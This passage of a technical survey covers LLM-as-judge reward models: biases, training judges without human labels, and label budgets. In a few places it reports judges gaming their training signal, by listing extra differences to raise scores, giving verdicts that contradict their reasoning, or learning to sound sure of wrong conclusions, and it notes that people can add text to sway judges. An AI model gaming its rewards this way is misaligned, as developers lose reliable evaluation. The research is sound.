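Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict's reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the human ones and how early the matching reasons appear in its list. With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judge had picked a winner first and justified the choice afterward. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the verdict-only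 version.

The judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* writes a list of criteria, gives a verdict on each and then picks an overall winner. A smaller model checks each verdict separately, using the two responses and one criterion but not the judge's overall choice. Suppose the judge picks A overall and on empathy, practical advice and brevity. If the smaller model also picks A on empathy, but picks B on practical advice and calls brevity a tie, the judge gets a third of the available reward for its criteria. This discourages the judge from marking every criterion in favour of a winner it has already chosen. Reference criteria, provided only during training, teach the judge what to look for.

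On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised that judge's overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Supervising the criteria raised overall accuracy to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%. The criteria-supervised judge also labelled preference pairs for training a Qwen2.5 policy with DPO. That policy averaged 48.8 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 when a scalar Skywork model supplied the labels. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on labels from a verdict-only version of the same judge, so it can't show how much of that lead came from supervising the criteria.

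Several of these papers found that a judge should earn credit for its reasons only when its verdict is correct. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded good critiques even after wrong verdicts, accuracy fell. *RightDiff* reports the same problem with a reward that added separate scores for the verdict and the reasons, because the judge could still earn some reward for plausible commentary after picking the wrong winner. In a separate test with no limit on how many differences the judge could list, it listed too many in order to raise its score. Rewarding the reasons alone is even worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried it, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

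The methods also differ in how much human writing they require. Human critiques are the best check on whether a judge identifies the same points people do, but they are expensive. *R-Align* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* mostly use references written by a stronger model, so the judge may learn that model's priorities.

### Position, length, style and self-preference

Spurious reasons often come from a few known biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured several of them by changing one irrelevant feature at a time and counting how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt again.

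Position bias makes a judge favor a response for where it appears, which the policy being trained doesn't control. This bias has become much smaller in the strongest judges. Swapping the responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for each of five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The bias persists elsewhere. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges rating overall quality saw each pair of responses in both orders. They chose whichever response came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. The usual correction is still to average over both orders, since telling a judge to ignore the order isn't enough.

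*PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, the length bias was 17.3% for language models and 12.9% for people. Since people also prefer longer answers, there is reason to compare a judge's length bias with theirs rather than with zero. The newest judges may have the opposite problem. All five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to turn against the better response when it contained padding.

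Developers often correct for length with a penalty during training. Lai and colleagues gave a response −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short reference answer, or more than 40% longer than a long one. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval instead estimate what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long.

Style has the largest measured effect. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and gave the pairs to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models showed this bias too. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed hardly any, so part of the effect may come from rewrites that made the response less clear. The usual statistical correction estimates the effect of features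 such as headings and lists on the verdicts and removes it from the scores, but it doesn't correct for tone, which is harder to count.

A test can also miss a bias if it changes only one of the responses. With an invented citation in the worse response, a typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, which looks like good judgement. With the citation in the better response, accuracy fell to 41%. In both cases, the models were marking down the response with the citation.

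If the reward is a probability, a bias can affect training even when it doesn't change the verdict. On 19 to 24% of prompts, depending on the test, changes to position, tone or citations, or a claim that most people preferred one response, moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its choice. An accuracy score would miss these shifts, but they would change the rewards given to a policy trained on the probabilities. People can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately by adding text to a response to sway the judge.

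Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is harder to measure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to give their own outputs higher scores, but those outputs may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which extends the question to models from the same family, argues that quality should be adjusted for before measuring bias. If a judge picks its own model's responses 60% of the time and people pick them 55% of the time (illustrative numbers), only the 5-point difference suggests bias. On tasks with known answers, correctness can replace human votes in this adjustment.

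The simplest way to correct for family preference is to use a judge from another model family or a panel of judges from several families. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes early attempts to reduce the bias by changing the style of the responses or the data used in the judge's later training. Family preference can't easily explain R-Align's advantage over verdict-only training, because the judges in both conditions came from the same Qwen3 models as the policy.

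## Can a judge be trained without human labels?

A developer can train a judge without asking anyone to compare responses, and on standard benchmarks it often matches a judge trained on a modest set of human labels. The labels can instead come from pairs in which one response is worse by design, questions with known answers, the judge's own most consistent verdicts, or a stronger model. All four approaches still depend on human input, usually in the starting model or the tests.

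### Pairs with a built-in loser

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on pairs in which the rejected response answers the wrong question:

1. The team took 20,582 prompts from WildChat that Mixtral, another language model, had classified as reasoning questions.
2. Mixtral answered each prompt, which gave the chosen response.
3. Mixtral then wrote a related but different prompt and a good answer to it. That answer became the rejected response to the original prompt.
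4. A judge assessed each pair 15 times. The team kept one judgement at random from those that picked the chosen response, and dropped the pair if there were none.
5. The team fine-tuned Llama on these judgements, then repeated step 4 with the improved judge. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original Llama.

For the ocean question, the altered prompt might ask for two desert animals. "Camel and scorpion" answers the altered prompt well and the original badly. But if the altered prompt asks for two ocean mammals, "Dolphin and whale" answers both prompts, so the label is wrong. Step 4 removes such a pair only if all 15 judgements contradict the label.

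The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. The team also trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations:

| Judge built on Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, one round | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
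| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Human labels, scalar model | 88.8 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The judge trained on human labels did better after one round, but the judge trained on constructed pairs finished 1.3 points ahead. That lead comes from Chat Hard, where many rejected responses answer a slightly different question, as they do in the constructed pairs. The resemblance probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same method applied to coding prompts lowered the Chat Hard score to 55.9%. On reasoning, the judge trained on human labels stayed about 4 points ahead.

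The gains were smaller on tests where people had chosen the better response. Agreement with human judgements on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. MT-Bench may have left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored only 79.1% on it.

### The labels hidden in the starting model

The main objection to calling this "training without human labels" is that Llama 3 70B Instruct had already learned from human preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a capable model that is already reasonably aligned with what people want. The constructed pairs may mostly teach such a model to apply preferences it learned earlier. People also wrote the WildChat prompts, and RewardBench's answer key relies partly on human checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*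 (2026), a survey, similarly notes that many self-trained judges keep a supervised starting model, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed. These methods still depend on earlier human labels, though avoiding the need for new ones is valuable to developers.

Researchers can test how much the old labels matter by starting from a model with no preference training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did this with pretrained Llama 3 models, which had only learned to predict text. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label the examples, favouring labels that are coherent with one another, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. On three tasks, including choosing the better of two responses to prompts from the Alpaca dataset, the fine-tuned models matched models trained on the reference labels and beat models trained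 on crowdsourced ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used ICM to train a reward model for moral judgements. Its accuracy was 71.3 to 75.4%, close to that of a model trained with human supervision.

These results weaken the objection, since earlier preference training evidently isn't always necessary. But pretraining text is full of people praising, criticising and correcting things, so a pretrained model has still learned about human preferences.

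*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models without annotators by using the feedback that users give in ordinary conversations with chatbots. This signal still comes from people, but nobody has to compare pairs of responses. The models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, outscored some reward models with 70 billion.

### Questions with known answers

Maths problems give more reliable labels than altered prompts do, because a solution that misses the known answer is definitely wrong. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used both sources. It trained Llama judges with GRPO on 5,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to MATH problems and 17,000 WildChat pairs built with the altered-prompt method.

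Each pair appeared in both orders within the same training batch. One version of the judge was rewarded only if it judged both orders correctly. With 8 billion parameters, that version got 45.4% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders, compared with 42.0% for the standard version.

The larger judge started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and improved on every test, but by very different amounts:

| Test | Before training | J1, 70B |
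|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.9 | 66.3 |

J1 barely improved on the human votes, which are the best test here of open-ended judging. Its gain of 0.4 points could be noise, since a score near 66% on about 10,200 votes has a standard error of about half a point. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on 237,000 preference pairs, scored 68.3% on the votes and 66.7% on correctness. J1 scored 2.0 points lower on the votes but 6.2 points higher on correctness. The two started from different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human labels.

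Still, the pattern makes sense. Training on wrong solutions teaches the judge to check answers, and training on answers to altered prompts teaches it to check relevance, but neither teaches it which of two correct, relevant replies people would prefer. The smaller J1 judge did gain 3.9 points on the votes, but it started at 56.4%, not far above chance.

J1 was trained on both kinds of pair together, so its results don't show how much the maths pairs helped it judge other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama only on pairs of right and wrong answers to grade-school maths problems. Its RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 79.3%, but the training helped with only some of the other tasks. Its safety score rose by 10 points, although the training data had no safety pairs, while its Chat Hard score stayed at 59%.

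Human-checked labels also influenced J1 indirectly. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep based on its RewardBench accuracy, so its RewardBench score is probably slightly too high. The PPE results don't have this problem.

### The judge's own consistency

A developer with pairs but no labels can ask the judge the same question several times and treat its most common verdict as correct. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the judge's past verdicts. For each pair, the judge writes eight judgements. The system counts a verdict for A as +1 and one for B as −1, averages the eight, and adds the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training. The sign of the total becomes the new label.

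Suppose the judge picks A five times and B three times. Counting A as +1 and B as −1, the current average is (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. If the earlier labels were B, B and A, their average is −0.33. The two averages sum to −0.08, so the new label is B. The three judgements that picked B get a reward of +1 and the other five get −1, even though they were the majority this time. If the sum is zero, no judgement gets a reward. The system also adds 0.1 for judgements that agree with the label and whose rationales most resemble the others.

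The team trained Qwen3-8B in this way on pairs from HelpSteer3. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO on HelpSteer3's human labels, and on labels from a plain majority vote:

| Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
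| Majority vote | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM gained 2.6 points on average, 1.0 more than training on human labels. Unlike the larger J1 judge, it also improved clearly on human votes. With three other base models, its average lead was between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The paper's abstract gives an average lead of 1.5%, but the mean of the four leads is 1.3 points.

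However, human labels helped select the training data. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight of the judge's verdicts matched the human choice, which left about 12,000 pairs. Removing easy pairs is sensible, but without labels nobody could tell the pairs the judge always got right from those it always got wrong. A developer could instead drop every pair with unanimous verdicts, but the paper doesn't test that. The judge trained on human labels used the same selection, so the comparison between the two judges is fair, but neither result shows how well the method would work on completely unlabelled data.

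### When a judge reinforces its own mistakes

Majority voting amplifies a judge's tendency to be right or wrong. If each judgement is right 60% of the time and the judgements are independent, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, and training on it makes the judge worse. More votes won't remove a bias that all the judgements share.

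A developer could miss this with the majority-vote judge in the table, because its RewardBench score rose by 3.7 points, almost as much as with human labels, while its RMB score fell by 4.6. Liang and colleagues attribute the judge's weak results to growing bias in the labels late in training. When they removed the memory of past labels from ConsistRM, its average score fell from 73.5% to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained judge's.

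With the memory, the share of ConsistRM's labels that matched the human ones rose from 80% at the start of training to 91.5% after 320 steps. The remaining errors had little effect on the judge's average, which was almost the same (73.3%) after the team used the human labels to remove the mislabelled pairs and retrained the judge.

Rewarding confidence was riskier than rewarding agreement. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, the team replaced the bonus for similar rationales with one for rationales to which the model assigned a high probability. JudgeBench accuracy fell from 56.1% to about 50 or 51%, depending on how they measured confidence. The team suspects that the judge learned to sound sure of wrong conclusions.

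*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) also warns that purely self-generated signals are often unstable and prone to drift. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) raises the same risk for Self-Taught Evaluators, whose later rounds could amplify the first model's biases. The risk is smaller for this method because the label depends on how the pair was built, and the judge can't change it. But the judge still writes the rationales, and a biased rationale stays in the training data whenever its verdict is right. The judge's reasoning score also fell from 83.9% in round three to 81.0% in round five, while its overall score kept rising. The drop could be noise, or the judge could have been specialising in one kind of flaw.

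### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger model can label any pair, including pairs about tone or style that have no checkable answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) used several such models, called teachers, to help train a GenRM for stories. The teachers first judged pairs that people had already labelled. Where their verdicts were reliable, the team used their reasoning as fine-tuning examples. Where their verdicts were inconsistent or changed with the order of the stories, the team saved the pair and its human label for a later round of reinforcement learning. The teachers also labelled new synthetic pairs, and the team kept a pair only if all the teachers chose the same story in both orders.

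This puts human labels where the teachers are least reliable. The agreement filter has the same limits as the one behind RewardBench 2's factuality items. It lets through any preference the teachers share, such as a bias toward ornate prose, and tends to remove the hardest pairs.

Labels from models can be much less useful than labels from people, as the early data selection for Skywork-Reward-V2 showed, though the gap may be smaller with newer models.

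Training a model to copy a stronger model's general reasoning doesn't make it as good a judge as training it on judgements does. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a Llama 70B model that had learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, none of them chosen to teach judging. It scored 86.9% on RewardBench and 46.0% on JudgeBench, well below J1's 93.3% and 60.0%.

Another limit is the number of calls to the teacher, which normally has to judge every response. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation*, the teacher instead provides one good answer per prompt. The small model then judges its own responses against that answer, without calling the teacher again.

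*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) points out that training a judge on verdicts from models such as GPT and Claude also uses human labels indirectly, because those models depend on a great deal of human annotation. The paper trains judges of images and text without such a teacher. For questions with short answers, it treats the model's most common answer as correct, and for open-ended questions, it plants errors in the model's responses.

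### Images and video

Planting errors suits video especially well, because software can damage one property of a clip without changing the rest. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models on 160,000 pairs, each containing a generated video and a version made worse in one of eight ways. For example, they cut the video into six segments and shuffled them, froze frames to make the motion stutter, or changed one detail in the prompt and generated the video again. Three of the eight methods used a weaker video generator.

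People checked each type of damage once, on 45 pairs, to confirm that viewers could see it. They agreed with the intended label on 96% of the pairs they checked. A few hundred human judgements therefore supported 160,000 labels. But people also had to decide which kinds of damage to include, and the model was not trained directly on flaws that nobody thought of.

The team compared the result, IsoVRM-Q2, with VideoReward, which has the same base model and design but learned from a larger set of human preferences. They also trained a third model, IsoVRM-VR, by starting from VideoReward and adding the constructed pairs. All four tests use human labels:

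| Test | Pairs | IsoVRM-Q2 (constructed pairs) | VideoReward (human labels) | IsoVRM-VR (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 69.0 |

The model without human labels lost on three of the four tests, though MJ-Bench-Video is too small for its 5-point gap to mean much. The abstract mentions only the win on VBench-2.0. Two of the four video generators in that test were missing from VideoReward's training data, and VideoReward underrated both.

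Li and colleagues also calculated how often each generator's videos would win on VBench-2.0 according to the reward models' scores, and compared these implied win rates with people's choices. They did this for IsoVRM-VR, which had learned from human labels too, so the comparison doesn't test a model trained without them:

| Video generator | People | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
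| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |

Both models ranked the generators in the same order as people did. IsoVRM-VR agreed with more of the individual human choices than VideoReward did, but its win rates were less accurate, differing from the human ones by 12.0 points on average compared with 9.9 for VideoReward. This can happen when a model is too consistent. If people prefer Kling to CogVideo 80% of the time, a model that always picks Kling is right on 80% of those pairs but gives Kling a win rate of 100%. Someone who used IsoVRM-VR to estimate how much better one generator is than another would overestimate the difference.

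A label-free model's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models for images and text without annotators, although it used one labelled benchmark to choose which of the model's internal layers to read. A higher benchmark rank didn't predict better results in best-of-N sampling. Where its reward model beat a majority vote, by 7 to 11 points, a training-free judge that used only each response's probability did equally well.

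Li and colleagues tested how useful their reward models were by training a video generator with each one and asking people to compare the videos. People preferred videos from the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to those from the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 comparisons. This is encouraging for training without human labels, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons covered only 80 prompts, each judged three times, and two judgements of the same pair agreed just 63% of the time. Even if all 240 judgements had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 62%.

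## How many human labels does a new task still need?

A new task needs human labels for training the judge to recognize good responses and for testing whether it can. Training can take about a hundred labelled examples, a few thousand, or none if people's ordinary use of a product shows what they wanted. Testing still requires people to judge examples from the task itself, usually at least a few hundred.

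Starting with a prompted off-the-shelf judge takes the least effort. Giving the judge written criteria or a few labelled cases takes a little more, and training it on the task's own labels takes the most.

### Criteria and a hundred labelled cases

Criteria don't reliably help if a model writes them without labelled examples. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Qwen3-8B picked the best of four responses 57.0% of the time on five RewardBench 2 domains. When it first wrote its own criteria for each prompt, its accuracy fell to 50.6%. Another model sorted 1,000 of the mistakes. In 34% of them the criteria left out something important, and in 24% they were too rigid or didn't fit the responses. Qwen had written the criteria from the prompt alone, so they couldn't account for how the four responses differed.

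*E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges for a shopping assistant on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Using a single set of criteria for the whole task raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 77.5% to 80.4% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 55.0% to 40.8%. Using new criteria for each item had the opposite effect, raising Qwen's accuracy to 65.7% and lowering Gemini's to 55.5%. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both presentation orders, so unstable or malformed answers may explain part of these drops. Either way, a developer needs labelled examples to tell whether a set of criteria helps.

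Labelled cases also make it possible to write better guidance. The team behind *Beyond Rubrics* took 100 cases from each domain and used them to produce an "evaluation skill", a set of instructions that the judge reads before every case in that domain:

1. A stronger model compares judgements of the 100 cases with the right answers, a few cases at a time, and drafts procedures for judging.
2. It uses the drafts to write five different procedures. The team keeps the two that work best on the 100 cases and adds a third that merges them.
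3. The stronger model adds specific rules to each procedure, based on further judgements.
4. The team keeps the version that scores highest on the 100 cases and tests it on the domain's remaining cases.

Under the skill for factual accuracy, for example, the judge checks every claim first. If the question is about the main ingredient in chocolate, the judge ranks the short answer "cocoa beans" above a long essay that adds coconut oil.

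The skills raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%, without changing either model's weights. Skills developed with one model also helped others, so the labels stay useful if a developer switches judges. Qwen gained most on safety, from 69.6% to 93.3%. Safety items depend on conventions about when a model should refuse, which a few examples can probably convey.

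A skill built for one task can lower accuracy on another. When Qwen used the skill for Focus, the domain about answering the question asked, its accuracy on factual items fell from 52% to about 41%. Examples also can't easily make up for missing expertise. On pairs of answers to health questions, skills built from 100 cases in each of seven themes raised Qwen's accuracy only from 53.5% to 54.3%.

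The 500 labels for the RewardBench 2 skills came from the benchmark's answer key. A developer with a new task would have to collect its labels.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 human comparisons in total for three humanoid robot tasks: packing an object into a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert watched pairs of recorded attempts and picked the better attempt in each pair. For each attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote 12 candidate sequences of frame-by-frame scores. The team chose one sequence per attempt so that the total scores agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible, then trained one reward model on the chosen scores. The model learned to predict numbers, as a scalar model does, although the paper calls it generative.

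After two rounds of practice with this reward model, the robot's success rate rose from 93% to 100% on the box, from 70% to 98% on the bottle and from 53% to 96% on the plate. The 100 comparisons can't explain all of this improvement. The robot also learned from two hours of human demonstrations per task, and the paper doesn't include a test of a reward model built without the comparisons. The comparisons may also have constrained the scores only loosely. The 100 pairs contained about 200 attempts, so most attempts appeared in only one pair. Each pair allowed 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of score sequences, and only one had to agree with the expert.

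### Training on the task

For *Rewarding Creativity*, professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them in both presentation orders on only about 1,400 of these pairs, which suggests a prompted judge would have been a poor substitute for them. The team trained a GenRM on the screenwriters' labels and on extra pairs where several AI models agreed, although an appendix describes the training labels as mostly machine-made.

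On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the trained 32-billion-parameter GenRM agreed with 68.3% of the screenwriters' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0%, and a scalar model of the same size as the GenRM with 54.1%. The comparison omits the untrained GenRM, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. Raychev and colleagues measured the effect of training on their 4-billion-parameter creative-writing judge, which rose from 60.0% to 83.2%, but another model had supplied both its labels and its answer key.

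Sun and colleagues trained their shopping judge without human labels for the training pairs. They collected a month of activity on Taobao, covering more than 120 types of behaviour, and worked backwards from each purchase. A language model turned the activity into conversations with a shopping assistant. If a shopper compared three products, for example, the model wrote a request to explain the differences. The preferred response fitted what the shopper did next. The model made the worse response by introducing one flaw, such as contradicting a product fact or ignoring an earlier preference. For the final recommendation, the pair was the product the shopper bought and a similar one they had considered.

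Training used about 6,700 examples. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rationales for the first stage and later checked the judge's factual claims. The table compares the three approaches on the two tasks where the same model appears in more than one column. "Best criteria" is the highest score among the methods that generate criteria or checklists.

| Judge | Task | Prompt only | Best criteria | 100 cases per domain | Trained on the task |
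|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2, without Ties | 57.0 | 57.0 | 70.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RewardBench 2, without Ties | 68.3 | 68.7 | 86.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Shopping | 55.0 | 65.7 | – | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Shopping | 59.0 | 63.3 | – | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shopping | 77.5 | 80.4 | – | – |

Training helped the Qwen models a great deal, but the larger one scored only 2.1 points higher than Gemini with written criteria, a lead of eight items on the 373-item shopping test. The paper's headline lead of 6.97 points comes from a version that can also look up product information and reviews, which raised its accuracy to 87.4%. A developer who can afford a strong off-the-shelf judge may therefore gain more from giving it the right information than from training a smaller judge.

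Training on data from the task also did not guarantee a good judge. A scalar model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base and trained on the same shopping pairs scored 66.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 76.9% with no shopping training.

Sun and colleagues then used their judge to train a shopping assistant and tested it on Taobao for 14 days. Compared with the control, the share of conversations that counted as effective help rose by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33 points. In an offline test, which better shows how much the specialised judge contributed, the assistant's average quality score was 0.653 before training, 0.715 after training with a Gemini judge that experts had calibrated, and 0.728 after training with the specialised judge. Training with the Gemini judge therefore achieved most of the improvement, though another model assigned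 these scores.

### Human labels and by-products of use

These projects use several kinds of signal, and only some require people to sit down and label examples:

| Signal | Kind |
|---|---|
| Screenwriters' choices between stories | Human labels for the task |
| One expert's choices between robot attempts | Human labels, pooled over three tasks |
| RewardBench 2's answer key | Existing labels from people, programs and models |
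| Shoppers' purchases and later browsing | By-product of use |
| Responses with a deliberate flaw | Labels from the way the pair was built |
| Story pairs on which several AI models agree | Model labels |

By-products of user activity, such as purchase records, are cheap and plentiful, but they don't directly measure quality. A shopper may buy an item because it was in stock or appeared first in the search results. These records exist only where a product already has users, so they can't help with a task that nobody has tried yet.

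The shopping project still used more than 1,200 human judgements, nearly all of them for checking. Annotators reviewed 500 training examples and approved 94.2% of them. Two experts judged each of the 373 test items, and a third settled disagreements. The experts could see what the shopper did afterwards, so their labels aren't an independent test of whether shopping behaviour reveals the better response.

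### A new model is not a new task

Past labels can go a long way when the task stays the same and only the models change. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, trained a scalar reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. Its AutoEval system, which went live on July 30, 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, uses that reward model to rate new models before people have voted on them:

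1. The system samples prompts and responses from recent comparisons on the site.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the two responses.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the system converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. The system combines these artificial votes with real votes on other models to calculate a rating.

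Arena's AutoEval uses a reward model to rate a new model in less than an hour. To test it, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released afterwards. The rank correlation between these ratings and the ratings from real votes was above 0.98. When two models' ratings were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

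These are the company's own results, and a ranking is easier to predict than individual votes. More importantly, the training votes and test prompts came from the same site. AutoEval therefore shows that old votes can rank new models on a familiar mix of tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks that Arena's visitors rarely bring. Arena notes that people's preferences shift over time even on the same site, and it updates each rating once enough real votes arrive. To extend the method to image generation, Arena trained another reward model on more than 3 million image preferences.

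### How many labels does a check take?

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of 200 labelled pairs. Another sample of 200 would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

where p is the measured agreement and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049, or about 5 points, so the true figure probably lies between 80% and 90%. Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed for a chosen margin. For 2 points,

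n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.02² ≈ 1,225

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A few hundred labels are enough to reject a poor judge but too few to choose between two good ones.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent and randomly sampled from the task. If 200 pairs come from only 50 prompts, the real margin is probably wider. The formula also assumes that the developer didn't use the same pairs to choose or improve the judge, so the final check needs separate pairs.

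Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more efficient than testing each on its own sample, because only the pairs where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose judge X alone is right on 20 of 200 pairs and judge Y alone on 10. X leads by 5 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √[(20 + 10) − (20 − 10)² / 200] / 200 = 0.053

The lead is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so Y could still be as good as X. With separate samples and agreement near 85%, the margin of error would be about 7 points.

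### Combining a few human labels with many model judgements

Often the real question is about the policy. A developer may want to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old one's. Human labels give an unbiased answer but are expensive, while a judge can compare thousands of pairs but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People label a random sample of the pairs, and the judge gives verdicts on that sample and on many more pairs:

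estimate = h + w × (J − j)

Here h is the new policy's win rate according to people, j is its win rate according to the judge on the same pairs, and J is its win rate according to the judge on the large unlabelled set. The weight w sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose people prefer the new policy on 57% of 200 pairs, and the judge picks it on 63% of those pairs and 62% of 10,000 others. With w = 1, the estimate is 57 + (62 − 63) = 56%. The judge overrates the new policy by about 6 points, but that bias appears in both J and j and cancels out. The remaining 1-point correction adjusts for chance in which pairs were sampled, since the 200 pairs seem to have been slightly more favourable to the new policy than usual.

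If the judge and people disagree on 30 of the 200 pairs, the margin is 5.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone. The best weight, about 0.7, lowers the margin to 5.0, which would take about 380 human labels to reach without the judge.

The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. With the best weight and an almost unlimited number of judge verdicts, n human labels are worth about n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of the judge and of people. If both prefer each policy about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

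| Agreement with people | ρ | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 68.3% (the story judge's accuracy) | 0.37 | 231 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 392 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1,053 |

A judge with 68.3% agreement barely reduces the number of human labels needed. With w = 1, it would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone, because the break-even point under these conditions is 75% agreement. The method therefore saves the most labels when the judge is already good, but judges are often not good on new tasks.

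The labelled pairs must also come from the same mix as the unlabelled ones. If people label only the easy pairs, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. The method does not directly reduce the 1,225 pairs needed to measure a judge's agreement with people to within 2 points, because nobody knows whether the judge agrees with a person on a pair until a person has labelled it. Reducing that number would require a way to predict where the judge goes wrong, such as the judge's own confidence.

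### When people disagree

More labels make an estimate more precise, but they can't create a right answer where people want different things. Suppose 70% of people prefer story A to story B, and every other pair in the test is split the same way. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better without knowing who that person is. Two randomly chosen people will agree even less often:

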